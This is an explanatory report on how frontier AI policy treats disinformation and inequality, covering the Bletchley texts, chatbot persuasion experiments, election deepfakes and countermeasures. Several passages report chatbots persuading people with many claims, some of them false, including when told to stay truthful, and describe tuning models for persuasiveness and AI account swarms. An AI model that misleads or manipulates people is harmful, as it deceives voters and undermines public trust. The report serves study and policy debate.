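# Disinformation and the amplification of inequality as harms in frontier AI policy

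## The two harms in the first frontier AI policy texts

Frontier AI policy is the body of laws, company commitments and international statements about the most capable general-purpose AI models. It took shape in 2023 and deals mainly with severe dangers: help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI systems that people can no longer control. From the start, its texts have also covered disinformation, which is false or misleading content spread to deceive, and the amplification of inequality, in which AI widens existing gaps between people, groups or countries. The weight given to these two harms has varied from text to text. It was already unequal in two founding texts of autumn 2023, a British government discussion paper and the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union agreed a week later.

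### What counts as frontier AI

The UK government wrote the discussion paper *Frontier AI* for the AI Safety Summit, which it hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The paper defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. The examples at the time were the language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) explains that "general-purpose" describes the range of things a model can do, while "frontier" compares its capabilities with those that already exist. A model therefore drops out of the category as better ones arrive, which is why Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, called frontier AI an "undefinable moving-target term" in a post quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety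 Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*.

*Frontier AI Regulation*, a proposal from July 2023, defines frontier AI by dangerous capabilities "sufficient to cause severe harm", to keep regulation focused on public safety. Some of its authors would have preferred to define the frontier by the aim of developing new and broad capabilities. Under the danger-based definition, a slow or diffuse harm must count as severe before it is a frontier matter. The British definition has no such test, and on paper it covers any harm from a sufficiently advanced model.

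Instead, the summit's scope limited which harms were covered. A diagram in the discussion paper includes frontier models and narrow systems with dangerous capabilities, such as models for bioengineering. It leaves out low-risk narrow systems and all weaker foundation models (foundation models are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks). A program that only sorts job applications would probably be out of scope unless somebody had first judged it dangerous. The boundary is also awkward for disinformation. The government expressly excluded DALL·E 3, an image generator, as too narrow, but then warned about realistic deepfakes (fabricated images, audio or video of real people).

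### False content, with and without intent

Disinformation differs from misinformation in intent. The UK government defines misinformation as incorrect or misleading information that people spread without meaning harm. Suppose that the evening before a local election, a voter receives a recording in which a candidate's cloned voice says she has withdrawn. The person who made the recording has produced disinformation. A neighbour who believes it and forwards it to the family chat is spreading misinformation, even though the file is identical. If an agency then uses two hundred false accounts to push this recording and others like it for weeks, it is running an influence operation, which is a coordinated and usually covert effort to change what a population believes or does.

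### Three things called inequality

"Inequality" covers more ground, and it helps to keep three meanings apart.

Unequal treatment by a system, or algorithmic bias, is the narrowest of them. It means systematic differences, without good reason, in how a system treats or serves groups of people. For example, a firm might rank job applications with a model that learned from its past hires, most of them men, and marks women down. The UK government notes that deleting the applicants' gender from the data seldom helps, because a model can infer such attributes from names, locations and other details that look irrelevant. A medical system that adjusts a dose for age also treats groups differently, but it may have good reason to.

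Unequal income needs no bias at all. In a companion to the discussion paper, the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), the Government Office for Science sketches a possible 2030 in which automation removes jobs in fields such as accounting and transport, while workers who can oversee and adjust the models do well out of it. A bookkeeper who loses her job in that world has suffered no discrimination. The software may treat every client and every employee alike. (The sketch is one of five scenarios, and the office is clear that none is a prediction.)

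The AI divide, or unequal capacity between countries, is a separate concern. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) reports that participants worried that developing countries may lack access to the technology needed to build AI but still feel the effects of its use. In a hypothetical case, a health ministry has to buy a diagnostic model from abroad and has nobody who can check whether it works in the local language.

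Bias, wage inequality and unequal national capacity call for different remedies. A developer can test a model for unequal treatment before release and partly correct it through the choice of training data or further training. No such test exists for wages, which depend on who adopts the technology and on tax and labour law. National capacity depends on chips, data and skilled people. Pre-release testing, on which the governments and companies at Bletchley Park agreed to work together, can therefore address bias but does little about the other two.

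### The discussion paper of October 2023

The UK government's *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023) sorts the risks of frontier AI under three headings: societal harms, misuse and loss of control. It gives them roughly equal space, about three pages each in the PDF edition.

False content appears under two of the headings. The societal harms include a part on "degradation of the information environment", where most of the harm is unintended. Models invent facts and state them with confidence. A user can then unknowingly repeat a false claim, or take a toxic substance as medicine because a chatbot suggested it. Search engines that answer with AI-written text may send fewer readers to news sites, leaving those sites less money for debunking falsehoods. People also begin to doubt genuine photographs. A separate part under misuse, "Disinformation and Influence Operations", covers deliberate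 deception. Cheap content lets more people spread disinformation, deepfakes escape detection, and a model can write a different message for every target. The two parts overlap slightly, because the government's list of societal examples includes political division through "malicious and non-malicious mechanisms".

The UK government's paper discusses bias in one place, under societal harms. There the government says plainly that frontier models "contain and magnify biases" in their training data, that the data favour dominant cultures, and that future models may be more biased if they learn from a web full of biased AI text. The paper discusses income only in a nearby section on labour market disruption, where the government calls the effects uncertain and allows that new kinds of work may roughly offset the jobs lost. An earlier section treats the concentration of AI in a few companies as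 a background condition that could aggravate other risks. The paper has no heading for inequality between countries.

The strength of the evidence does not explain this arrangement. The government could cite work on bias by NIST, the US standards agency, and guidance from Britain's data protection regulator. It supported its claim that individually tailored disinformation is more persuasive with a footnote to a news article about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. There was also firmer evidence on disinformation, notably experiments in which readers correctly distinguished text by GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, from human writing about 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. But those experiments measured whether people can spot machine-written text, not whether it changes their minds.

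A more likely explanation is that people who assess security look for adversaries, which disinformation has and a biased lending model usually lacks. A second companion paper, the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, defines a threat as "a malicious risk involving an actor with intent". Two of the six risks it ranks as most significant concern false content: erosion of trust in information, and political and societal influence. Bias has no entry of its own. It appears under "insecure use and misuse", alongside data leaks, and in a remark that synthetic media reflect existing prejudices.

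One idea in the discussion paper could have given bias more prominence. At the end of the part on bias, the government remarks that discrimination by a model "can be seen as a kind of alignment problem", since the system behaves in ways its developers did not intend. Alignment is the work of keeping an AI system's goals and behaviour in line with human values and intentions, and misalignment is a central worry behind loss of control. On this view, a hiring model that marks women down and a future system that escapes its operators have the same fault at very different scales. Under loss of control, the government counts medical algorithms that have misdiagnosed patients among the misaligned systems already in use, but it does not give bias more prominence.

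The idea also has the weakness that it depends on what the developers intended. A model that learns to predict whom a firm would have hired is doing what its developers asked, even if it reproduces the firm's prejudices. To call that model misaligned, one must put human values above the developers' instructions, and someone must then decide whose values to use.

By this time the UK government had already chosen misuse and loss of control as the summit's topics. Its introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), gave biological and cyber attacks as the main examples of misuse. It left misinformation, bias, discrimination and mass automation to "existing international processes" and each country's own policy, but added that it did not mean to minimise them. Neither list mentions disinformation, so officials could include it as a form of misuse or leave it to others as a form of misinformation.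 The Government Office for Science warned against dividing the work too sharply. It argued in its Annex A that work on today's risks is good preparation for some future ones, and that chasing unpredictable future risks at the expense of clear near-term ones "would be inefficient".

### The Bletchley Declaration

The countries at the summit, including China and the United States, agreed on a common text, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The declaration opens with the benefits of AI, then covers its risks in general, then frontier AI and, later, inclusion.

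| Passage | Harms in it | What the signatories do about them |
|---|---|---|
| Risks of AI in general | Unfairness, bias, deceptive content | Welcome efforts in existing forums; affirm that the issues are urgent |
| Risks at the frontier | Misuse and loss of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology; amplified disinformation | Resolve to intensify cooperation; set a joint agenda |
| Inclusion | Digital divide, development gap | Welcome policies that help developing countries build capacity |

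In the general passage, the signatories call all the issues "critically important" and affirm "the necessity and urgency of addressing them". The next passage opens with "Particular safety risks". The verbs distinguish the two passages more clearly than this opening, which might only mark a change of topic. On fairness and bias, the signatories "welcome" what others are doing, while on the frontier they "resolve to intensify and sustain our cooperation". The agenda near the end covers only frontier risk. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), a study of the government bodies that grew out of the summit, interprets "safety" in the Declaration as tied to the frontier. The verbs fit that interpretation, although the word also appears in the general list, between "regulation" and "appropriate human oversight".

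Both passages cover disinformation, under different names. The general passage describes the capability to "manipulate content or generate deceptive content" as a source of "unforeseen risks", although the host government had described those risks in some detail a week earlier. In the frontier passage, the signatories are "especially concerned" about biotechnology and cybersecurity, and they add cases in which frontier systems "may amplify risks such as disinformation". This wording gives disinformation a lesser standing, because it treats disinformation as an older problem that frontier AI makes worse, whereas frontier AI brings dangers of its own to biotechnology and cybersecurity. The promise of closer cooperation still covers disinformation, and the signatories ask developers to guard against misuse, problems of control and "the amplification of other risks".

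If disinformation was named because frontier AI can amplify it, bias qualified too, since the host's own paper had just described models that magnify bias. The words "such as" leave room for other harms, so omitting bias does not exclude it. But an official who later searches the frontier passage for a mandate will find that it mentions disinformation but not bias.

The signatories treat the other two kinds of inequality differently. They mention inclusive growth and note that AI is already used in employment, but they do not mention lost jobs or wages. They discuss the gap between countries as a matter of development policy, calling for help and wider participation, but do not commit to measuring it as a risk.

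Not all the delegates accepted this order. *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the UK government's summaries of the first day's roundtables, shows that the discussion of misuse covered only biological, chemical and cyber dangers. A separate roundtable on the integration of AI into society discussed election disruption and global inequality. That group, chaired by Marietje Schaake of Stanford University, called societal risks "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". Kamala Harris, then US vice president, also applied the word "existential" to such harms in London that day. In a remark that Michael Frank quotes in CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, she asked whether it is not existential for an old man when he loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm. The UK government summary is milder, reporting that participants held "a range of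 views as to which risks should be prioritised" and wanted current harms tackled with the same urgency as those at the frontier.

The Bletchley Declaration recognised both harms, but of the two, only disinformation appears in its passage on frontier AI. This difference raises the question of how a recognised harm gains or loses priority.

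## How AI produces persuasive falsehood

Since the Bletchley summit, researchers have tested much of the claim that frontier AI can amplify disinformation. Someone who wants to spread a falsehood has to produce it, fit it to an audience, respond to people who argue back, and make it look widely believed. AI makes all four tasks easier, but it helps far less with reaching people and getting their attention, which were already the propagandist's main difficulties.

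### Making the content

AI-written text persuades about as well as human-written text. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 4,829 participants, in which a language model's arguments shifted attitudes even on polarised policies such as a carbon tax. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research that grew out of the Bletchley summit, lists studies comparing AI and human text. In one, with 25,982 participants, AI text moved opinion by 9 percentage points and human text by 8. In another, AI propaganda moved readers by 21 points and real covert propaganda by 23. A state that already employs good writers therefore gains volume and speed from AI but hardly any persuasive power per message, while a lone operator can produce what would otherwise take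 a staff of writers.

Audio works well for forgery. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker 80% of the time, whereas fakes that combine video, audio and text seem easier to catch. Audio would be a sensible choice for faking a candidate's withdrawal on the eve of a local election, and cloned voices have already been used in real calls to voters.

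AI has lowered the language barrier for foreign disinformation operations, which no longer need native speakers to write their posts. But the advantage varies by language. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts, notes in its *Preliminary Report* (July 2026) that even models built on dozens of languages perform well in only a few.

None of this puts the content in front of anybody. Distribution often costs more than production, as Bengio and colleagues note, and AI-generated items make up only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media. (That share may be too low, since good AI text is hard to recognise.)

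### Tailoring it to one person

Campaigns have long wanted to send each voter a different message. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025) describes how they were held back by the need to profile each individual and write every version. A language model does the writing almost for free. The British government was already worried about this in 2023.

Experiments since then have mostly found small gains from personalising messages. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) gave some chatbots each participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and in some versions nine further details such as age and party. Personalisation added 0.43 of a percentage point to the persuasive effect on average, and no method added more than one point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion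 using AI*, also found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. A few studies cited in the *International AI Safety Report* found gains of around three points.

These results are weaker evidence about targeting in the wider sense, which includes choosing the topic for each person. Hackenburg and colleagues assigned the topic, so they could not measure what a campaign gains by, for example, talking to a pensioner about hospital closures and to her grandson about rent.

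### Answering back

AI persuades people more in conversation than through a single written message. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom and had each talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging two to ten rounds of messages with the model. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The effect, measured as the difference between the two groups' average ratings afterwards, was 9.4 points for the average version of the chatbot. A conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, moved people 2.9 points further than a 200-word message by the same model. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

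The UN Panel draws on this work when it writes that post-training raised persuasiveness by up to 51% and that prompting "added another 27%". Post-training is further training a model receives after it has learned from a large body of text. Here the researchers trained a second model to predict how much a reply would persuade the listener. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that anyone can download, this raised the effect from about 6 points to about 9, the result that best fits the 51%. With the large commercial models, the same method added only 0.6 of a point on average.

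The 27% comes from a separate comparison of two instructions. Chatbots told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points, and those told to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. The two percentages therefore cannot simply be combined, although the Panel's "another" might suggest that they can.

Relative gains also sound larger than they are. Suppose a chatbot raises the average rating from 50 to 58, a shift of 8 points. If training makes it 51% more persuasive, the shift grows to about 12 points (8 × 1.51), and the average ends at 62. Four extra points on a 100-point scale is a lot by the standards of political persuasion, but it doesn't mean that half the audience changed their minds.

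Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the best combination of model, training and prompt would shift opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. The Panel also mentions a model that moved "opposition voters" by up to 25 points, which is probably a version of this estimate. If so, "voters" is misleading, because the participants rated policy statements, not candidates.

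Changing voters' views of candidates is harder, at least in the United States. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments around the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, in which the chatbot was randomly assigned to argue for one of the leading candidates. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) reports that the chatbot for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while opposition voters among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles shifted by about 10 points. Roughly a third of the effect lasted more than a month, according to an online summary of the paper.

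Stated voting intentions also shifted, by 2 to 3 points in the United States, 8 to 10 in Canada and 6 to 9 in Poland. These figures compare people who talked to chatbots supporting opposing candidates, so each combines the effects of both chatbots. Intention to vote for Mark Carney rose by 5.0 points from before to after a conversation with the chatbot supporting him, while the difference between the two chatbot groups was 8.4 points. In the American experiment, chatbots also made a candidate's existing supporters about 2.5 points more likely to say they would vote.

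In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared chatbots with campaign videos in an August 2025 experiment with 12,988 participants. A video of 30 to 60 seconds raised support for letting illegal immigrants qualify for in-state college tuition by 13.5 points over an unrelated video, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3 points. The chatbot conversations also took longer, with a median of seven turns and 614 words, which may explain some of their larger effect.

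Chen and colleagues also failed to reproduce the general advantage of the fact-based instruction. It helped some models slightly but reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 points to 12.7. The 27% is therefore an average for one set of models, and a newer model may behave differently.

The results for models from 2026 are stronger. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested systems including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 against human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The toughest opponents were 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for cash prizes. The debaters moved people by 8.3 points. The AI systems beat them by 4.6 points and beat professional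 canvassers by 5.9. In a test with real money, Claude Opus 4.6 raised donations to a children's charity by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with 7 pence for canvassers who had worked for the charity's fundraising firm.

Most of this advantage seems to come from the amount of text the AI systems produce. They wrote 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited an AI to human length and speed, its fact-checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had spent eight hours practising against it.

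Five to ten months later, however, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### Whether the claims have to be true

A chatbot that persuades by making many claims will make some false ones. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use information, compared with fewer than 10 otherwise, and the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. A plausible reason is that a model asked for many supporting facts runs short of good ones. David Rand, who worked on both this study and the one on voters, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." An operator can therefore spread falsehoods without asking for any, which blurs the line between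 disinformation and misinformation.

The UN Panel reports that between 15% and 40% of claims from "optimized models" were likely misinformation. This range comes from *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* (Argyle, 2025), a commentary in *Science* that used it to describe variation among the models in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, without restricting it to models tuned to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues report that 19% of all claims scored 50 or less out of 100 for accuracy, and that about 30% were inaccurate in the most persuasive combinations. An AI system with web search gave the scores, which agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84).

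The Panel adds that false claims are "just as persuasive as true ones". Five months earlier, Bengio and colleagues had identified a gap in the evidence on whether AI systems are equally good at producing true and false beliefs. Both draw on Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 work, so they disagree about how strong a conclusion it supports.

Some evidence supports the Panel. In the 2025 experiments, the number of false claims made no clear difference to the persuasive effect after controlling for the total number of claims. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to the actual share of false claims.

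But these are correlations between whole conversations. A direct test would give one group a true claim and another group a false version of it. The closest the 2025 study came was instructing a chatbot to use fabricated information. The chatbot's share of false claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, and its persuasiveness did not rise. That difference was too small for the test to show much about whether false claims persuade better than true ones.

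It also matters that participants were giving opinions on policy, since an opinion that rents should be capped is neither true nor false. A made-up statistic may move someone towards a view that real statistics would have supported just as well. Convincing a voter of a false claim, such as that the polling station has moved, is a different task and closer to what Bengio and colleagues were asking about. They do cite an experiment on trivia questions, in which AI systems shifted beliefs about the right answer by 17 points and human persuaders by 9, but few people care much about a trivia answer. The Panel's statement fits these political conversations, where listeners largely failed to filter out the false claims, but the experiments do not establish it as a general rule about beliefs.

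### Many agents at once

AI can act as a single persuasive partner, but it can also imitate a crowd. The UN Panel uses the term "synthetic consensus" for AI content that falsely suggests broad public agreement, and cites a 2026 article in *Science* by Schroeder and colleagues on malicious AI swarms. A swarm is a group of AI agents (programs that can carry out long tasks by themselves) that run many accounts in pursuit of one goal.

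If the agency with two hundred false accounts used human staff to push its fake recording before a local election, it would have to pay them for every hour of posting, and tired staff copy and paste. AI agents can give every account a consistent biography and style, answer strangers at any hour, and reuse wording that has drawn replies for other accounts. This makes it cheaper to coordinate the accounts and adapt what they post. The accounts still have to pass a platform's identity checks and reach real people, and Hackenburg and colleagues expect those checks to become stricter as AI improves.

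Researchers know little about how well swarms work. The large conversation experiments paired one person with one persuader, so they don't measure how two hundred agreeing strangers would affect someone's opinion. Bengio and colleagues report that AI companies that have investigated influence operations on their own services found little sign that people widely shared the material. Those investigations cover only the operations that the companies noticed.

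### From paid participants to the public

The participants in these experiments were paid volunteers, and in the 2026 study they spent a median of 14 minutes in conversation. Few voters would give a stranger's chatbot that long. As a rough illustration, suppose a campaign offers a conversation to a million voters, and the 2% who finish it move by 10 points. The average across the million would move by 0.2 points, or 0.08 points after a month if 40% of the effect lasts.

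Outside the laboratory, people also hear opposing arguments and may distrust the source. Participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) points out, but they had no rival campaign to listen to. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct misconceptions about economics and persuaded people less when they thought it was politically biased.

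There are two reasons not to dismiss the laboratory results. Participants in the 2025 British study could collect their fee after two turns but stayed for seven on average. And politeness towards the researchers does not easily explain an effect still measurable after five months or more.

Hundreds of millions of people already talk with general-purpose chatbots every week, some of them about politics. A slant in one of these chatbots would reach its users without anyone having to recruit them. The company behind it, or anyone able to tamper with it, would therefore be a more worrying source of influence than a campaign that has to advertise its own chatbot. The experiments with unfamiliar chatbots do not measure this kind of exposure, and trust built up over months of use could make its effect stronger.

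### What the countermeasures achieve

Training models to be truthful is the most direct remedy, and some evidence suggests it need not make them unpersuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues trained open models to imitate 9,000 persuasive conversations, the share of accurate claims rose by 4.9 percentage points while persuasiveness hardly changed. This is weak evidence, because the training was not designed to teach honesty. Bengio and colleagues warn that developers must first settle what counts as true, and that training for truthfulness can reward subtler deception that is harder to detect. Telling a model to be honest is not enough either. Commenting on the voter experiments, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai observed that the chatbots spread inaccuracies "even under explicit instructions to remain truthful" (quoted in Nature Asia).

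Companies can also monitor what their models write, but they lose access to the output once somebody runs a downloaded model on a private machine. This gap is serious because the small Llama model, after its persuasion training, matched or beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Monitors also need to recognize manipulation. The chatbots in the voter experiments mostly relied on courtesy and evidence, as a good tutor does, so a filter strict enough to stop them would also interfere with a great deal of honest teaching.

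Bengio and colleagues found no good evidence that labelling content as AI-generated makes it less manipulative. This is not very surprising, since a label tells readers where an argument came from but doesn't address its claims. Labels meant to help viewers recognise fake video do help somewhat. In one study, warnings raised the share of AI-generated videos that people identified from 10.7% to 21.6%.

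Watermarks are hidden signals that software can read to establish where a file came from. They work best against careless forgers, because skilled ones can remove them, particularly when using a downloaded model. Some researchers propose marking genuine material instead, with cameras and recorders that sign what they capture. A newsroom could then look for a signature on the candidate's supposed withdrawal, but a missing signature would prove little until most devices add one. Automatic detectors are not dependable either, since they do about 50% worse on deepfakes in circulation than on the usual test sets. Bengio and colleagues think that combining several of these methods can make up for some of their individual failings. Even combined, they would help only with forged recordings, not with a chatbot that openly argues from false statistics.

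Teaching people about AI is the safeguard with the weakest support. Bengio and colleagues report limited evidence that it protects people, and in one study, people who knew a lot about AI or used it often were as easy to deceive as others.

Limiting the AI's replies to human length and speed in the 2026 experiments cut its effect by 4.2 points. This is the clearest measured effect of any intervention, although the limit was not meant as a safeguard. A company could impose similar limits on political conversations in its own chatbot if it accepted less useful answers, but an influence operation with its own copy of a model would have no reason to do so.

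## What AI disinformation does to elections and public trust

The persuasion experiments measured how much a chatbot can influence people who agree to talk with it. Whether AI disinformation changes elections is a separate question, and claims about it often merge four steps: someone makes the content, people see it, some of them believe it, and some of those believers vote differently or stay home. The number of people affected shrinks at each step. For example, if a fake reaches 100,000 voters in an electorate of a million, 10% of them believe it, and 5% of those believers change their vote, it moves 500 votes, or 0.05% of the electorate, which matters only in a very close race.

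Reporters can usually document that a fake exists, but platforms hold most of the data on who saw it. Measuring its effect on belief and behaviour takes surveys or experiments, which hardly anyone has ready in the last days of a campaign.

### Four incidents

Two days before the New Hampshire presidential primary of January 2024, voters received an automated call in a cloned version of Joe Biden's voice, telling them to save their vote for November. State investigators estimated that between 5,000 and 25,000 calls went out. Steve Kramer, the political consultant who commissioned them, later said he wanted to warn people about AI. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million, but a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of voter suppression in 2025. Nobody knows how many people believed the call. Biden won easily as a write-in candidate, but some people may have stayed home and lost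 their chance to vote.

Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election of 30 September 2023, a recording appeared in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, and the journalist Monika Tódová seemed to discuss how to rig the vote. It spread during the legally required silence before polling day, which made it harder to rebut. Šimečka's party finished about five points behind its rival Smer, which had led most polls for months. Some commentators later suggested that the recording had swung the election, but there is no good measure of how many voters heard it or believed it. It may have had some effect, but five points is a lot to attribute to one audio clip.

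Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate whom polls had given little chance, won the first round of Romania's presidential election in November 2024 after a surge on TikTok. The Constitutional Court annulled the election in December. According to the United Nations Panel, test accounts on TikTok reportedly saw content for one candidate several times as often as content for a rival. The Panel adds that TikTok disputes this and that the annulment remains legally disputed.

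AI's part in the Romanian case is easy to overstate. The court mentioned artificial intelligence among the digital technologies that it said the campaign had used without transparency, and it also cited undeclared funding, but its decision did not depend on any particular deepfake. The main allegations concerned coordinated accounts, paid influencers and the platform's recommendations. Recommendation systems are AI in a broad sense, though not frontier AI, and neither coordinated accounts nor paid influencers require a language model. The Panel discusses the case in a box on deepfakes and electoral integrity, so readers could mistake it for a deepfake case. The court cancelled a national vote on suspicion of manipulation, and nobody has established how many votes the TikTok campaign moved.

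Days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake video imitating a bulletin by the national broadcaster, RTÉ, showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. Meta, which owns Facebook, removed the video, and Connolly won with about 63% of the vote. The video didn't prevent her victory, but with such a wide margin, the loss of a few thousand supporters would be hard to detect.

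The Irish fake was also easier to refute than the Slovak one, because Connolly and RTÉ could both deny it immediately and any newspaper could check it. Šimečka and Tódová had to convince people that a private conversation had never happened.

### The 2026 midterms

In the United States, AI fakes have moved into paid political advertising. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks campaign advertising, found 33 ads made or enhanced with AI by May 2026 and 164 by September (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). By October it had found 220, worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 election cycle, according to *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), an explainer from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. After the vote, Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026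 midterms* (2026) put the total at $187 million and attributed 90% of the ads to Republican-affiliated groups.

The group's counts are too low because they include only ads that a disclaimer, a news report, an ad-tracking firm or the group's own coders linked to AI. Some of the growth may come from people looking harder, but that can hardly explain a rise from $50,000 to well over $100 million.

Campaigns were wary of AI until recently. A November 2025 study cited by PolitiFact found that they feared a bad reaction from the press and the public. Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, told PolitiFact that the Trump administration's regular use of AI imagery had been "a really normalizing force".

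In September, 69% of the AI campaign ads that the Wesleyan Media Project had found carried no disclaimer about their use of AI. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than 70% of AI campaign videos lacked one in October. No federal law requires a disclaimer. At least 29 states prohibit or restrict AI in campaign ads, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*.

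Some of these ads would work even with a label. Xinhua describes one that put a Republican candidate for governor cheek to cheek with Hillary Clinton. Another showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, laughing at cards that read "Death to America". A viewer can know such a scene is invented and still think a little less of the candidate, as with a hostile cartoon.

Campaigns paid to show people AI-generated ads, so people certainly saw them, but the effect on votes is much less clear. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reports that after heavy losses in the midterms, Republican strategists think campaigns are still learning to use AI. James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, won the Senate race in Texas. These results suggest that running the most AI ads doesn't give a side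 a large, dependable advantage. They don't rule out a small one, because Talarico might have won by more without the deepfakes. To measure the effect, a campaign would have to run its ads in some randomly chosen areas and not in others.

Voters also ask AI questions directly. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which 8% of American adults said they had asked a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. It also describes an audit by Kevin Greene of Princeton University, who found that answers about when, where and how to vote were generally right about 92 to 95% of the time, with lower accuracy in Spanish than in English or Chinese. If every one of those users had asked one such question, around five in every thousand American adults would have received a wrong answer. These mistakes are misinformation rather than disinformation because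 nobody intends them, but for a voter who turns up on the wrong day, the result is much the same as with the New Hampshire call.

OpenAI reported in October 2026 that it had stopped an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). Some legitimate outlets published the stories, giving the operation an audience, which propagandists usually struggle to reach. The editors evidently believed the stories, but publication doesn't show how many readers did or whether the stories changed anyone's vote.

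### What a count of deepfakes can show

Between July 2023 and July 2024, the security company Recorded Future counted 82 deepfakes impersonating public figures in 38 countries, a figure the UN Panel cites. Political deepfakes had thus spread well beyond a few rich countries.

The count of 82 fakes can't show how common they are, because researchers can only count fakes that somebody noticed. It also doesn't measure influence, since a clip with a dozen viewers counts the same as one with ten million. About a quarter of the 82 were financial scams that used a politician's face to sell an investment and had no electoral purpose.

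The Panel adds that 30 of the 38 countries held elections in the period or had them planned for 2024. Deepfakes and elections may be linked, but this figure could overstate the link, because more than 70 countries had national elections in 2024 and fact-checkers look hardest where a vote is near.

Counts of AI use in elections also mix deception with open use. NPR (2024) reported that in Indonesia, the political party Golkar used AI to make a video of Suharto, the dictator who died in 2008, endorsing its candidates. Hardly anyone can have thought the video was a real recording. Suharto's former son-in-law, whom Golkar also supported, won the presidency soon afterwards, but that doesn't show that the video helped him win.

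The UN Panel claims more than its cases support. It writes of "documented cases of elections being heavily influenced" by deepfakes of candidates. The incidents it describes show that fakes circulated before elections, but none includes a measured change in votes, and the Panel acknowledges that experts disagree about AI's part in these incidents.

### Three slower harms

AI could damage public life even if fake content never decided an election. The UN Panel names three such harms. Epistemic erosion is the gradual weakening of people's collective ability to tell truth from falsehood. The liar's dividend is the advantage a wrongdoer gains when genuine evidence can be dismissed as fake. Synthetic consensus is a false appearance of public agreement, which AI swarms could create.

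The liar's dividend, the benefit of dismissing true reports as fake, has the best direct evidence. A mayor filmed taking a bribe can call the film a deepfake without proving it, because he only has to give his supporters a reason to doubt. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested this in *The Liar's Dividend*, using experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of real political scandals, and some then read a statement in which the politician dismissed the story as misinformation. These false denials raised support for the politician when participants had read about the scandal, but did little when they had seen a video of it.

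This is only partly encouraging, because the experiments took place between 2020 and 2022, when few people had seen a convincing AI video. Claims that a video is fake have since become much more plausible, so real footage may now be easier to dismiss. Walker (2026) reports in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* that experts now worry about voters doubting real material as well as falling for fakes.

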